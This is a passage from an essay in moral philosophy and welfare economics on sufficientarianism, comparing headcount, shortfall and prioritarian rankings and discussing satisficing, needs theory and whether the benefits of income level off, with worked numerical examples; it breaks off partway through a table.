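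The shortfall rankings do worse here if we apply them to units of the drug. Total shortfall is 10 under either plan. Squared shortfall is 10 with equal shares and 50 with unequal ones, so a council that minimised it would choose equal shares and let all ten people die. The mistake is to count units of the drug instead of what they do for people, since a patient given four units still dies. If the council measured years of life, it would find ten large gaps under equal shares and two under the other plan, and both shortfall rankings would favour saving the eight. Headcount suits all-or-nothing benefits, but a shortfall ranking can handle those too if it measures the benefit to people.

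Headcount can also be useful as a statistic even if it is a poor guide to policy. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, separate judging whether each person has enough from ranking outcomes in which some do not. An official can publish the percentage of people with enough and use another rule to decide whom to help first. Casal, who criticises sufficientarianism, and Robert Huseby, who defends it, both reject headcount for that decision.

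Basili and his co-authors also allow for several ways to have enough. In their model, a person might have enough with moderate health and a good education, or with excellent health and a basic education. They measure her shortfall as the number of steps to the nearest combination that is enough. They study two rankings, one that minimises the average shortfall and one that compares the largest shortfall first, then the next largest, and so on. In the three-person example, the largest shortfall is 2 under Q and 8 under both P and R, so the second ranking picks Q as well.

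### What headcount commits us to

Economists often examine a ranking by looking for a short list of principles, or axioms, that only this ranking satisfies. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, do this for headcount. They measure welfare from 0, the worst possible life, to 1, the best, and use four principles:

1. **Monotonicity.** If someone gains and nobody loses, the outcome is at least as good as before.
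2. **Separability.** When we compare two outcomes, the level of anyone who does equally well in both makes no difference.
3. **Prioritarian threshold.** There is a level such that it is better for everyone to be exactly at it than for one person to be below it while all the others share some other level, however high.
4. **Absolute individual improvement.** Suppose A is better than B. If we raise one person to the top of the scale in A, then B cannot become the better outcome, whatever happens to that person in B.

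Headcount is provably the only complete and transitive ranking that satisfies all four principles. None of the principles explicitly requires fairness between persons, but together they imply that swapping two people's positions does not change an outcome's rank.

Absolute individual improvement is the hardest to accept. Suppose A gives two people 0.8 and 0.4, while B gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Someone who adds up welfare will prefer A, by 1.2 to 0.7. Now raise the first person to 1 in A and to 0.9 in B. The first person now gains only 0.1 from A, while the second still loses 0.2. B has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.4, so switching to B seems reasonable. Absolute individual improvement rules out that switch for anyone who preferred A at the start.

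Alcantud and colleagues do not defend these principles. They say that anyone who finds one of them unacceptable must reject headcount, and point out that headcount also conflicts with the standard egalitarian Pigou–Dalton condition. Under this condition, transferring welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one does not make an outcome worse, as long as their positions are not reversed. To put their example on a scale where 10 is enough, suppose one person is at 12.5 and another at 0. A transfer of 5 leaves them at 7.5 and 5. Headcount ranks this as worse because neither person now has enough.

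Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, derive headcount from a different set of principles: symmetry between persons, separability, and what they call sufficientarian judgment. Roughly, the last principle is that if everyone has the same and a change to what one person has makes the outcome worse, no change to what a second person has can more than make up for it. Both proofs therefore rely on a limit to how far one person's gain can offset another's loss. Anyone who thinks a large enough gain can offset a small loss has a reason to reject headcount.

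In *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism*, Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021) instead treat the threshold as given and study rankings based on each person's gain or loss relative to it. They first transform the welfare numbers, which allows them to give a large loss more than proportional weight.

Their ideas come from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. The simple rankings give odd results there. If T is 10, a baby who will live at level 6 adds 4 to total shortfall, so someone who minimised shortfall would count her birth as bad even if she would be glad to be alive. Her birth makes no difference to the headcount ranking, but that ranking treats each additional person at level 10 as an improvement. These results are a reason to use the simple rankings only for a fixed population.

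### Gambles

Headcount can favour a gamble over a sure improvement that stops short of the threshold. Suppose a patient is at 2 and the threshold is 10. One treatment will certainly raise her to 9. Another has a 1% chance of raising her to 10 and a 99% chance of reducing her to 0. A doctor who maximises the expected number of people with enough must choose the gamble, because the safe treatment cannot get the patient to 10. A doctor who minimises expected shortfall chooses the safe treatment, because its shortfall is 1 and the gamble's expected shortfall is 9.9.

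The gamble in this example is obviously bad for the patient. Segall describes a more evenly balanced case in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, with a threshold of 20. Agnes has an illness that has left her at either 0 or 11, with equal probability, and she has to choose a treatment before the doctors find out which. Treatment X adds 10 only if she is at 0, leaving her at 10 or 11. Treatment Y adds 10 only if she is at 11, leaving her at 0 or 21. Both give her an expected level of 10.5. Agnes could rationally choose X, but a rule that favours lifting people over the threshold requires Y. Minimising expected shortfall favours X, because her expected shortfall is 9.5 under X and 10 under Y.

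The shortfall rankings can also conflict with what is good for the patient. Segall's Bob can have treatment X, which will certainly leave him at 21, or treatment Y, which is equally likely to leave him at 19 or 30. His expected level with Y is 24.5, so he will want Y unless he is very cautious. An official who puts shortfalls first must choose X, because Y has an even chance of leaving him one point below the threshold. If a thousand people were in Bob's position, she would choose X for all of them, even if they all wanted Y.

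A sufficientarian might reply that her principle is for choosing between people and has no bearing on one person's gamble. Segall doubts this, because the priority sufficientarians give to people below the threshold does not depend on those people gaining more from each benefit. He sees no reason for that priority to disappear when only one person is involved. She might also reply that the threshold applies to outcomes and not to chances. Segall finds this consistent but puzzling, because someone who would insist on lifting a patient over the threshold when success was certain would then have no view if the chance fell to 99%.

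### Where to put the threshold

Critics pose a dilemma for sufficientarians who accept the negative thesis. Nielsen (2017) sets it out in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* while defending a version of the view. A low threshold, such as having one's basic needs met, makes the gap between the super-rich and people who barely get by irrelevant to justice. If the threshold is as high as contentment, someone who is mildly dissatisfied and someone who is starving both fall below it, which understates the urgency of hunger.

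Casal uses the example of a hospital to illustrate the problem with a low threshold. The hospital already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a huge donation that pays for rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best films, and its managers arbitrarily give all of this to a few patients. Casal thinks this is unfair, but the negative thesis implies that the managers have done nothing unjust. We could object if we raised the threshold to include good films, but then a patient without films would not have enough, just like a patient without painkillers.

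The choice of ranking affects how serious this is. With squared shortfall, lacking painkillers can still count as far worse than lacking films under a high threshold, because the gap is much larger. With total shortfall, once T is above everyone's level, min(x, T) equals x for each person and the capped sum becomes the plain sum, so minimising total shortfall amounts to maximising total welfare. In the three-person example with a threshold of 30, R reduces total shortfall the most, so the council would help the person who is already best off.

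Huseby responds by setting two thresholds, a lower one at the basic means of subsistence and an upper one at contentment. Hunger can then take precedence over discontent, while discontent still counts. Huseby adds that people may find it harder to be content when many others are much better off, so the upper threshold gives some indirect reason to limit inequality. Two thresholds fit our sense of urgency better than one, but Huseby has to justify both, and his principle still doesn't cover favouritism among people who are all content.

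Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with the "shift thesis". If our reasons to benefit someone weaken as she becomes better off, the shift thesis holds that the rate at which they weaken changes abruptly at the threshold. A graph of the weight of a small benefit against the recipient's level would bend at that point. Squared shortfall has such a bend, because the weight it gives to a small benefit is 2 × (T − x) below the threshold, which falls steadily to zero at T and then stays there. But Shields allows benefits above the threshold to keep some positive weight, so he can choose a modest threshold and still object to the hospital managers.

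Nielsen thinks that Shields needs to explain how the threshold compares with our other reasons. If other reasons can outweigh it, sufficiency is just one consideration among several, and we might sometimes have to help a prudent person who already has enough before an imprudent person who does not. If nothing can outweigh it, Shields has to accept verdicts he criticises other sufficientarians for reaching. Nielsen would have Shields choose absolute priority. But it is not obvious that a sufficientarian should mind if sufficiency is one weighty consideration among others. Most of us would let a very large benefit to someone comfortable outweigh a very small one to someone just below the threshold.

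### Is the line arbitrary?

The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Some sufficientarians say that people should have the resources for meaningful agency. Arneson replies that agency comes in degrees and that no single level has special significance for justice. He also argues that a small change in the facts should not make a large difference to what we ought to do. Casal similarly finds it strange that someone could go from absolute priority to none the moment she reaches the threshold.

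The sudden drop is the easier problem to fix. Benbaji (2006), in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, proposes that priority should shrink as a person approaches the threshold and reach zero there. A person just below the line then has only slightly more priority than someone just above it. Squared shortfall has this property, but headcount and total shortfall do not.

But this does not settle where zero should be. Timmer responds that a threshold can belong to the best conception of justice even if no fact about human nature fixes it. He adds that Rawlsians also give some benefits sharp priority over others, so they too must defend sudden changes. We accept lines like this in law. Nobody thinks that a person's judgment improves sharply on her eighteenth birthday, but a country needs a voting age. This is a fair defence of having some line, but the fact that every line is somewhat arbitrary would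 not justify a voting age of 40.

The exact position of the threshold matters more under some rankings than others. In the three-person example, P ranks first by headcount when T is 10, but Q ranks first when T is 8. When T is 9, P, Q, R and doing nothing all tie. Q ranks first by total shortfall whenever T is above 2 and below 21, and by squared shortfall whenever T is above 2 and below 37. Council members who used either shortfall measure could therefore disagree widely about how much is enough and still agree to help the worst-off person.

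Another response is to treat the threshold as a range. *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability* explores how an interval of sufficiency levels can produce an incomplete ranking, in which some pairs of outcomes are not ranked against each other. For example, one outcome could count as better than another only if it does better at every level in the interval. With an interval from 8 to 10, P and Q would then be unranked by headcount, but Q would still be better by total shortfall. This approach avoids false precision, but someone using headcount would need another reason to choose between P and Q.

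### Does anything give the threshold its importance?

The philosopher Roger Crisp bases the threshold on compassion. He holds that a person has enough when an impartial and compassionate spectator would no longer feel compassion for her. Crisp imagines a spare bottle of expensive wine that could go to either a rich or a super-rich resident of Beverly Hills. Egalitarians and prioritarians have a reason to give it to the rich resident. Crisp thinks it doesn't matter who gets it, and many people will agree.

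Segall argues that nothing, including compassion, can make the threshold important. Compassion is a virtue of the person who helps. If Smith escapes poverty by striking gold, nobody has shown compassion, but sufficientarians still think the outcome is better.

Segall next considers whether the extra weight could come from the recipient's own good. He borrows Paul Weirich's example of a spoonful of caviar that would give equal pleasure to a hungry homeless person and a wealthy connoisseur. A sufficientarian would give it to the homeless person, but the recipient's own good cannot explain this preference because either person would gain the same amount. Benefits to other people do not explain it either. With a threshold of 20, sufficientarians prefer levels of 21 and 22 to levels of 19 and 25, even though the total is lower and the better-off person loses.

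The extra weight must therefore come from an impersonal value, one that can make an outcome better even if it is better for nobody. Egalitarians can appeal to equality, and prioritarians to the greater importance of helping people the worse off they are. Segall considers virtue, desert, autonomy, priority and fairness, and concludes that none gives sufficientarians a comparable value. Priority comes closest, but it supports weights that decline gradually rather than a threshold.

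This argument is strong when x measures welfare, because x then already includes everything that makes a benefit good for its recipient, and a threshold has to add something beyond that. It is much weaker when x measures food, housing or health care. If housing above a certain level doesn't improve anyone's health or autonomy, a planner can stop at that level without appealing to any special value. The threshold would then be instrumental, like the 100 pills, and utilitarians could accept it too.

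Segall also limits his argument to claims about which outcomes are better, so it does not refute Doyal and Gough's view that people have a duty to provide one another with enough. The designer of a welfare objective cannot avoid his argument as easily, because an objective scores outcomes. She would have to say that the score measures how far someone has met a duty, not how good the outcome is.

### Gains above the threshold

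The Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. The shortfall rankings violate it because they don't count gains above the threshold. Suppose T is 10 and three people are at 10, 12 and 15. If the third rises to 27, total shortfall stays at zero, so the two outcomes rank equally. Headcount also violates the principle below the threshold. If three people rise from 2, 3 and 4 to 9 each, the number with enough is still zero.

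Nielsen discusses a more dramatic example, adapted from Shields, with six people and a threshold of 5. In outcome B all six are at 5. In outcome A, five of them are at 1,000 and the sixth is still at 5. Nobody is worse off in A, but a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis cannot prefer it.

Nielsen defends this verdict by arguing that if a person at 5 has a secure income, good housing, good health and an autonomous life, it is meaningless to suppose that someone else's life is 200 times better. He thinks people reach a level of well-being above which more resources no longer help them. If he is right, the sufficientarian ignores no gains and does not violate the Pareto principle. Knight replies that if nobody can rise above the threshold, the rule that puts people below it ahead of people above it never applies. Nielsen's argument is also less convincing when the other person is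 at 6 rather than 1,000, because someone could have everything he lists and still be a little better off with time to learn the piano.

The usual repair is to add a tiebreaker, so that when two outcomes have the same total shortfall, the council prefers the one with the higher sum of welfare. To see why this satisfies the Pareto principle, suppose some people gain and nobody loses. If any of the gainers was below the threshold, total shortfall falls, so the new outcome wins. If all the gainers were already at or above it, total shortfall stays the same and the sum rises, so the new outcome wins on the tiebreaker. The same repair works for headcount.

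Alcantud and colleagues show that repairing headcount involves a tradeoff, because headcount satisfies a principle they call noninterference. Suppose A is better than B, and one person's level rises in both outcomes, or falls in both, while everyone else's stays the same. If that person is still better off in A, noninterference requires that B not become the better outcome. They cite a proof that no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both noninterference and even a weak form of the Pareto principle, unless it always follows one person's interests.

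An example with a threshold of 10 and the plain sum as the second rule shows the conflict. Outcome A gives two people 30 and 12, and outcome B gives them 15 and 20, so A ranks higher, by 42 to 35. Then the first person has an accident that reduces her to 14 in A and 12 in B. She still does better in A, but B now ranks higher, by 32 to 26, which violates noninterference. The ranking reverses because the case for A depended on her large advantage there, which has shrunk from 15 to 2, though the reversal may seem to punish her for her accident. Giving up noninterference seems worthwhile if it lets us say that a gain to one person with no loss to anyone else is an improvement.

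### How much priority?

The second rule makes a difference only when two outcomes tie on the first. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same. In a large population, ties will be rare. An official can nearly always find someone below the threshold whom a little more money would help, so she may never consider gains above it.

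Knight calls this the excessiveness objection and presses it on four grounds: the size of the benefits, the number of people who would receive them, responsibility and desert, and distribution above the threshold. In his example, the threshold is 100, and we can either move one person from 99 to 99.1 or move someone else from 100 to 1,000. Lexical priority requires us to help the first person. It still requires this if a million people could rise from 100 to 1,000, if the person at 99 got there by gambling away a fortune despite warnings, or if the small gain would destroy a fair distribution among everyone above the threshold.

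Some sufficientarians, including Crisp and Huseby, accept lexical priority. Huseby sees it as an advantage because it prevents benefits to people at the top from outweighing benefits to the worst off. T. M. Scanlon's well-known example supports him. A technician at a television station is suffering terrible electric shocks, and his colleagues can rescue him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Most people think his colleagues should rescue him however many viewers there are. The example is persuasive because his suffering is extreme and each viewer loses little. It does not show that someone at 99, on a scale where 100 is enough, should have the same priority. So the case for lexical priority gets weaker as the threshold gets higher.

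Knight suggests that sufficientarians give enough a heavy weight instead. One formula that does this is

W = c × (sum of xᵢ) − (sum of gᵢ²)

where c is a positive number that sets how much an ordinary gain counts. Every gain raises W, so the formula satisfies the Pareto principle, and it also has the bend that Shields describes. With c = 1, the three programmes score −37 for P, 27 for Q and −27 for R, so the council picks Q. If c is greater than 10, it picks R.

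The threshold does not tell the council which value of c to use. Knight accepts that a sufficientarian who gives up lexical priority has more to specify than a prioritarian. The sufficientarian must say where the threshold lies and how much more benefits below it count. A prioritarian need only say how quickly a benefit's importance declines as people become better off, and can ask what the threshold adds.

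## The case for maximising welfare

Prioritarians already have a reason to help the badly off first, so they can ask what a threshold adds. Utilitarians ask the same question, as do economists who equate welfare with getting what one prefers. They all hold that a benefit to someone who has enough is still a benefit, so anyone who passes it up when it requires no sacrifice needs a reason.

Suppose everyone in a town has enough. A manufacturer offers the town's clinic 500 free hearing aids, which would help people with slight hearing loss follow conversations in noisy rooms. The clinic has idle staff who could fit them, and the manufacturer will scrap them if the clinic refuses. An official who counts only shortfalls has no reason to accept them. Yet the usual reasons for refusing a gift, such as its cost or somebody else's greater need, do not apply.

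An objective that ignores gains above the threshold also ignores losses there, which strengthens the case for maximising welfare. Suppose 10 is enough on some welfare scale, and a retired couple are each at 30. They lose their savings, their garden and most of their friends, and each falls to 10. Their shortfall is zero before and after. If their losses lifted a stranger from 9.9 to 10, an official who minimised total shortfall would have to welcome the change, even though the three people's combined welfare would fall by 39.9.

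A tiebreaker resolves the hearing aids case but does not help the couple, because the official compares shortfalls first and the stranger's 0.1 decides the case. To protect the couple, she has to give welfare above the threshold some weight of its own. She then accepts the maximiser's main premise and disagrees only about how much weight that welfare should get.

### A curve instead of a threshold

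Utilitarians have long argued that money does more for the poor than for the rich, so maximisers do not have to treat every gain in income as equally important. Suppose a person's welfare is the square root of her income in thousands of pounds. If her income rises from £4,000 to £9,000, her welfare rises by 1, from 2 to 3. If it rises from £64,000 to £69,000, her welfare rises by only 0.31. A utilitarian with £5,000 to give away will therefore choose the poorer person, without any principle that favours the poor.

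Prioritarians apply a curve of this kind to welfare itself, which gives extra weight to the badly off. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, a prioritarian gives a badly off person extra weight because of her own level, whether or not anyone else is doing better.

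Functions that rise more and more slowly like this are called concave. The square root is one example. For the three people from the previous section, whose welfare levels are 2, 9 and 15, the square roots add up to 8.29.

- Raising the first person by 6 gives √8 + √9 + √15 = 9.70.
- Raising the third person by 12 gives √2 + √9 + √27 = 9.61.
- Raising the third person by 14 gives √2 + √9 + √29 = 9.80.

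So the council should help the first person if the third would gain 12, but should help the third if she would gain 14. With a cap at 10, the size of her gain could not change the decision, because she is already above 10 and none of her gains count.

A sufficientarian will say the curve is wrong because it leads the council to leave the first person, who is desperate, at 2 when someone already comfortable can become very comfortable. A maximiser can reply that 14 is more than twice 6, and that if the result still seems wrong, the council should use a more sharply bending curve. The next table gives the gain the third person would need to match a gain of 6 for the first.

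| What the council adds up | Matching gain for the third person |
|---|---|
| Welfare | 6 |
| Square roots of welfare | 12.95 |
| Logarithms of welfare | 45 |
| Minus one divided by welfare (−1/x) | No gain is large enough |
| Welfare capped at 10 | No gain is large enough |

The −1/x curve never goes flat, so it has no threshold and every gain adds to the total. But the third person can add at most 1/15, or 0.067, however much she gains, while the first person adds 0.375 by going from 2 to 8. A prioritarian can therefore always favour the first person in this example and still take the hearing aids.

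The curve and the cap still differ when many people stand to gain. If twelve people rise from 15 to 30, they add 12/30, or 0.4, to the total under the −1/x curve, which outweighs the first person's 0.375. Under the cap, no number of such gains would be enough. Sufficientarians who like Scanlon's example of the technician will prefer the cap here. But most towns pay for parks and libraries while another ambulance would still save somebody, and few residents think this is monstrous. I expect most people to want very strong but not unlimited priority for the worst off, which a steep curve provides.

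Sufficientarians can fairly point out that curves have arbitrary features too. A prioritarian has to choose how sharply the curve bends and where zero lies on the scale. If we add 10 to everybody's level, the three people start at 12, 19 and 25. Raising the first by 6 now adds 0.78 to the sum of square roots, and raising the third by 12 adds 1.08, so the council should help the third person instead, even though only the numbering has changed. The capped ranking stays the same as long as the threshold also moves up by 10. So a prioritarian who calls the threshold arbitrary should be able to explain what kind of life scores zero.

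### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Utilitarians think the curve over welfare is a mistake. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone who must choose between societies, knowing she has an equal chance of becoming each member of the one she chooses. If she is rational and cares only about how her own life will go, she will choose the society with the highest average welfare. In the three-person example, average welfare is 10.67 if the first person gains 6 and 12.67 if the third gains 12, so she picks the second option.

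To many people this looks reckless, since she has a one-in-three chance of ending up at 2. Harsanyi's answer depends on measuring welfare by the gambles people would accept. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then B is halfway between A and C on her scale. If a chooser dreads life at 2 more than the numbers reflect, the numbers are wrong, because a correct scale already includes her fear of a bad life. Applying a further curve to that scale would count the fear twice.

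Harsanyi also proved that a planner must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities if two conditions hold: everyone, including the planner, ranks gambles by expected utility, and the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. The planner cannot cap individual utilities or apply a curve to them without breaking one of these conditions.

A woman, the only person affected, can have a welfare level of 9.5 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 16. The gamble has an expected value of 10, so on Harsanyi's measure she prefers it. A planner who maximises the expected square root of welfare picks the safe option, which scores 3.08 against 3.00 for the gamble. A planner who caps welfare at 10 also picks it, by 9.5 to 7. Both overrule her preference without benefiting anyone. This is Segall's complaint about Bob, and it counts against prioritarians as well as sufficientarians.

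The proof is valid, but it does not show that a scale built from gambles measures how well a person's life goes. Two people could be equally badly off and differ in how much risk they would take to improve their lives. A prioritarian can therefore keep a separate measure of welfare and apply the extra weight for the worse off to that. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, some people favoured a guaranteed floor, but this does not settle the matter because they were choosing between incomes. A utilitarian can explain at least part of their caution by the diminishing value of extra money.

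### Letting people decide when they have had enough

Harsanyi thought that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her. This gives maximisers another argument against thresholds, because nobody else should then decide when she has had enough. A woman whose diet and housing both meet an official standard might still want a guitar. She knows her own life better than a needs theorist who may say she has no further need, and the guitar may matter more to her than the last improvement to her diet did. Griffin's scholars, who preferred books to exercise equipment, could make the same argument.

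On this view, people set their own stopping points. A person stops spending on housing when another pound spent there would do less for her than a pound spent elsewhere. If rents fall or her income rises, she may move her stopping point. She can therefore have enough of every good at current prices and still welcome more money.

Fellner and Göhmann, in *Human Needs, Consumerism, and Welfare*, trace how economists came to describe welfare this way. In 1871 William Stanley Jevons wanted economics to maximise pleasure. He thought people's more refined needs were harder to satiate, and that the desire for objects of taste, science or curiosity had hardly any limit. Alfred Marshall confined economics to the material side of well-being and doubted that pleasure and pain explained all human action. In 1932 Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means for different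 ends, and treated the ends as each person's own business. After that, Fellner and Göhmann argue, economists could interpret utility only as the satisfaction of choice.

They criticise this development and call its result the "consumerist claim", that people buy what they want and that getting what they want maximises their welfare. But people often buy things by mistake, out of habit or because of advertising, so purchases are poor evidence of what they want. Getting what one wants also does not always make one's life better. In Parfit's example, you meet a sick stranger on a train and hope that she recovers. If she does and you never hear about it, your wish has come true, but your life seems no better.

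Careful preference theorists qualify both halves of the claim. Harsanyi counted only the preferences a person would have if she knew the facts and reasoned well, and he excluded malicious ones. Others count only preferences about a person's own life, which handles the case of the stranger on the train. These repairs are sensible, but they require somebody to work out what a person would want under better conditions, so theorists regain some of the authority they were supposed to give up by relying on preferences. People who want little because they are used to having little are the hardest case for this approach, and a later section returns to them.

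Even so, the argument from choice is strong above the threshold. An official who overrules a hungry woman's choice can at least point to the harm she will suffer, but he can't do so when he gives no weight to a well-fed woman's wish for a guitar. He may be right that others have no duty to buy it for her, but her life might still be better with it.

The council cannot decide whom to help from preferences alone, though. Each of the three people prefers the programme that benefits her, and no programme makes anyone worse off than doing nothing. To choose between the programmes, the council has to compare one person's gain with another's. Robbins thought economists had no scientific way to make this comparison. A maximiser who wants to add up satisfied preferences therefore has to defend a common scale, just as a sufficientarian has to defend a threshold.

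### From Simon's house seller to Slote's hotel manager

Some opponents of maximising appeal to satisficing, an idea introduced by the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. Simon objected that economists credited people with information and powers of calculation that nobody has. He did not think that people should want less. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he describes someone selling a house who regards any price of at least $15,000 as satisfactory. He considers the objection that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, and replies that she may not have both offers in front of her. Buyers often arrive one at a time, and she has to accept or refuse each offer before she sees the next.

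A seller who knew the odds could calculate her acceptance price by working backwards. Suppose she must sell within three days and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000.

1. On the third day she has to take whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average.
2. On the second day she should therefore accept $15,000 or more. Her expected price from that day on is $16,000.
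3. On the first day she should hold out for more than $16,000, so she accepts only $18,000.

These thresholds come from maximising, and the seller always prefers $18,000 to $15,000. Simon argues that real sellers don't know the odds. They start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. He expects this aspiration level to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. He also tried the method on two chess positions. Sixteen further moves allowed about 10²⁴ lines of play, but by looking only for a good move he had to examine fewer than 100.

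In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) said that managers can satisfice by finding either the best solution for a simplified model of the world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither method is always better. He called these theories of how to decide rather than what to decide. Elsewhere he defined substantively rational behaviour as behaviour that suits a person's goals in given conditions, and he took those goals as given. A utilitarian with limited computing power could therefore follow all his advice without having any reason to stop valuing additional welfare at a threshold.

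Slote's bolder claim, which he began to defend in the 1980s, is that an option that is merely good enough can be the right choice in itself. In one of his examples, a poor family's car breaks down outside a hotel late at night. The manager offers them a free cabin and goes down her list until she finds one that is in good repair and large enough, without looking for the best one. Slote thinks she acted well, and surely she did.

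But the manager also saves time by stopping early, so a maximiser may approve as well. To test Slote's claim, we need a case where the better option takes no extra time. Suppose the keys to two empty cabins are on the desk, and the manager knows that only one cabin has a heater. Handing over the key to the unheated cabin would be strange and a little mean.

The philosopher Philip Pettit made a similar point in his reply to Slote. He accepted that a policy of taking the first good option can be sensible, since it may produce better results than constant searching. But he argued that once someone judges one of two available options to be better, she has a reason to choose it and no reason to choose the worse one. If she chooses the cold cabin over the warm one, the fact that it was good enough explains why she did not reject it, but not why she preferred it.

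### Preventing good for no reason

In 2006 the philosopher Ben Bradley raised a more damaging objection to satisficing consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible if its results are good enough. He argued that every version he could construct allows people to prevent good things for no good reason.

Suppose a food official will have done enough if total welfare in her district reaches 100. A shipment on its way will bring the total to 130 without any action from her. She phones the driver and has him dump the food in a lake, so the total is only 100. She gains nothing, but by this standard the result is good enough, so her act is permissible. Even if she need not work all weekend to raise the total from 100 to 130, it is much harder to accept that she may go out of her way to stop it from rising.

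The theory has worse implications when the threshold applies to total welfare. If the district's total is 140 and one resident contributes 20, under the theory the official may kill him, because the remaining 120 is still good enough.

The obvious repair is to let people do less than the best only when doing better would require a sacrifice. The official could then stay at home at the weekend but could not dump the food for fun. Bradley argued that attempts of this kind fail too. If a rival supplier offers her a free lunch to get rid of the shipment, letting it through would mean giving up the lunch. The result without the shipment is still good enough, so the repaired rule lets her dump the food. To block this, the defender has to say how large a sacrifice must be to excuse a given loss of good. Whether someone may do less than the best then depends mostly on the size of the sacrifice and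 very little on the mark of 100.

Chappell has a more promising reply. He limits how much effort morality can require of a person, but adds that she must do the most good she can with whatever effort she makes. The food official fails this test, because leaving the driver alone takes no more effort than telephoning him. The hotel manager with two keys must hand over the better one, because doing so takes no more effort than handing over the other.

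Slater rejects this attempt to rescue the theory in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*. One difficulty is that doing the right thing can take a great deal of willpower. A man in a murderous rage may need more effort to hold back than the ceiling on effort allows anyone to demand of him, but we still think he must hold back. Chappell's condition still seems to deal with gratuitous waste, but it does so by requiring people to maximise welfare within that ceiling. It limits how hard they must try, but doesn't permit them to treat further welfare as worthless.

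Bradley's objection applies only partly to the capped objective. An official who maximises the capped total must not dump food that hungry people would have eaten, because that would increase the shortfall. She must not kill the resident either, as long as she counts a dead person as having a shortfall, because the cap prevents other people's surplus from offsetting his loss. But she may dump food that would have gone only to people who already have enough. A tiebreaker, or any positive weight on gains above the threshold, would rule this out.

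### What needs theorists can answer

Needs theorists first reply that an official cannot maximise a single total because one need cannot substitute for another. This is a good argument against adding needs together, but it does not show that any need has an upper limit. A government could score each need separately, refuse to trade one for another, and still try to raise every score indefinitely. It could also work on whichever need it was furthest from meeting, and continue after all of them had passed the threshold. To show that the objective is satiable, a theorist must also show that each need is satiable.

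A related reply is that no single scale of welfare exists. Fellner and Göhmann stress that theories of need distinguish independent and incommensurable needs, whereas economists' preference theory relies on one measure of value. Simon met the problem as a young man in Milwaukee, where two officials shared responsibility for the city's playgrounds. They agreed on the aims of the programme but argued constantly about whether to spend money on maintenance or on staff to supervise play. He had learned from textbooks that they should compare the return on the last dollar spent on each. Simon recalled that they couldn't, because nobody had a measure of what either kind of spending produced. One official thought of a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the other as a place where children played together with adult help.

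Thresholds can help people in this position. Simon discusses someone who is comparing two jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, but has no common measure for them. She can set a minimum for each and take a job that meets them all, without deciding how much sunshine is worth a thousand dollars. A council could treat food, housing and companionship the same way.

But this is an argument for thresholds as a way to decide. Someone without a complete scale can still see that an option is better if it is better in one respect and worse in none. Amartya Sen used "maximising" in a weaker sense that covers such cases, to mean choosing an option that no available alternative beats. On this view, the clinic should still take the hearing aids. If needs have no common measure, a planner also cannot add a shortfall in housing to a shortfall in food, which is a problem for the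 many sufficientarians who want to minimise the total shortfall. Simon's minimums also rise when good jobs are plentiful, so they are a poor model for a fixed standard of need.

Needs theorists and many other critics add that a duty to promote welfare without limit would demand too much. A doctor who maximised total welfare would give up almost every holiday and most of her salary, because someone else could always benefit more from her time and money. In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case quotes the philosophers Brad Hooker, who expects many of us to find such demands morally unreasonable on reflection, and Liam Murphy, who says they strike nearly everyone as absurd.

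The objection is powerful, but it concerns what we may require of the doctor. Her holiday does not make a patient's recovery any less good. A maximiser can agree that she has done her duty and still think the world would be better if she did more. Scalar consequentialists drop the idea of duty altogether and rank acts only as better or worse.

Case argues that scalar and satisficing consequentialism are no less demanding than the maximising kind. This is plausible at least for satisficing with an absolute threshold. The doctor has to keep giving while millions of people are below the threshold, and if the threshold is high and the world is poor, she may never be able to stop. If we want to protect her holidays, we should directly limit the sacrifice we ask of her. The objection that maximising demands too much has even less force against a public agency, which has no welfare of its own to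 lose. Its staff and taxpayers do, but a welfare objective that covers everyone already counts their losses.

Doyal and Gough have a better defence of a satiable objective, because they treat needs as claims on other people. If the objective measures how far a society has met those claims, it should stop rising when the society has met them all. Its designers can accept that the hearing aids have value and still hold that nobody had a claim to them. However, as is already clear from Segall's argument, the objective then no longer measures how good an outcome is.

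That drawback is small for an agency with a narrow job. A fire brigade has done its job when it has put out the fires and prepared for the next ones, and a town that wants music lessons can pay somebody else for them. Even a utilitarian might give the brigade a satiable objective, because money it does not need can go to other services. She would object only if the same objective were used to run the whole town, since nobody would then be responsible for anything above the threshold.

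The remaining defence, which even a maximiser could accept, is the factual claim that more provision does nothing for people who have enough.

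## Do the benefits of provision level off?

Suppose a town raises its clinic's budget every year, and each year the residents' health improves by less than the year before. As the section on needs theory explained, these shrinking gains do not show that the gains will ever stop, so researchers need other evidence to find out whether they do.

### A plateau and a logarithm

Researchers often describe the effect of income on well-being with a logarithm, W = a + b × ln(x), where x is income. Doubling x adds b × ln(2) to W, whether the person starts at $20,000 or $200,000. An extra $1,000 therefore raises W about ten times as much for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $200,000. On a chart marked in dollars, the curve soon looks flat, but it never stops rising.

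The next table compares this curve with a plateau and with a curve that gets ever closer to a limit. (The scores are invented.)

| Income | Plateau from $40,000 | Approach to a limit of 40 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $20,000 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
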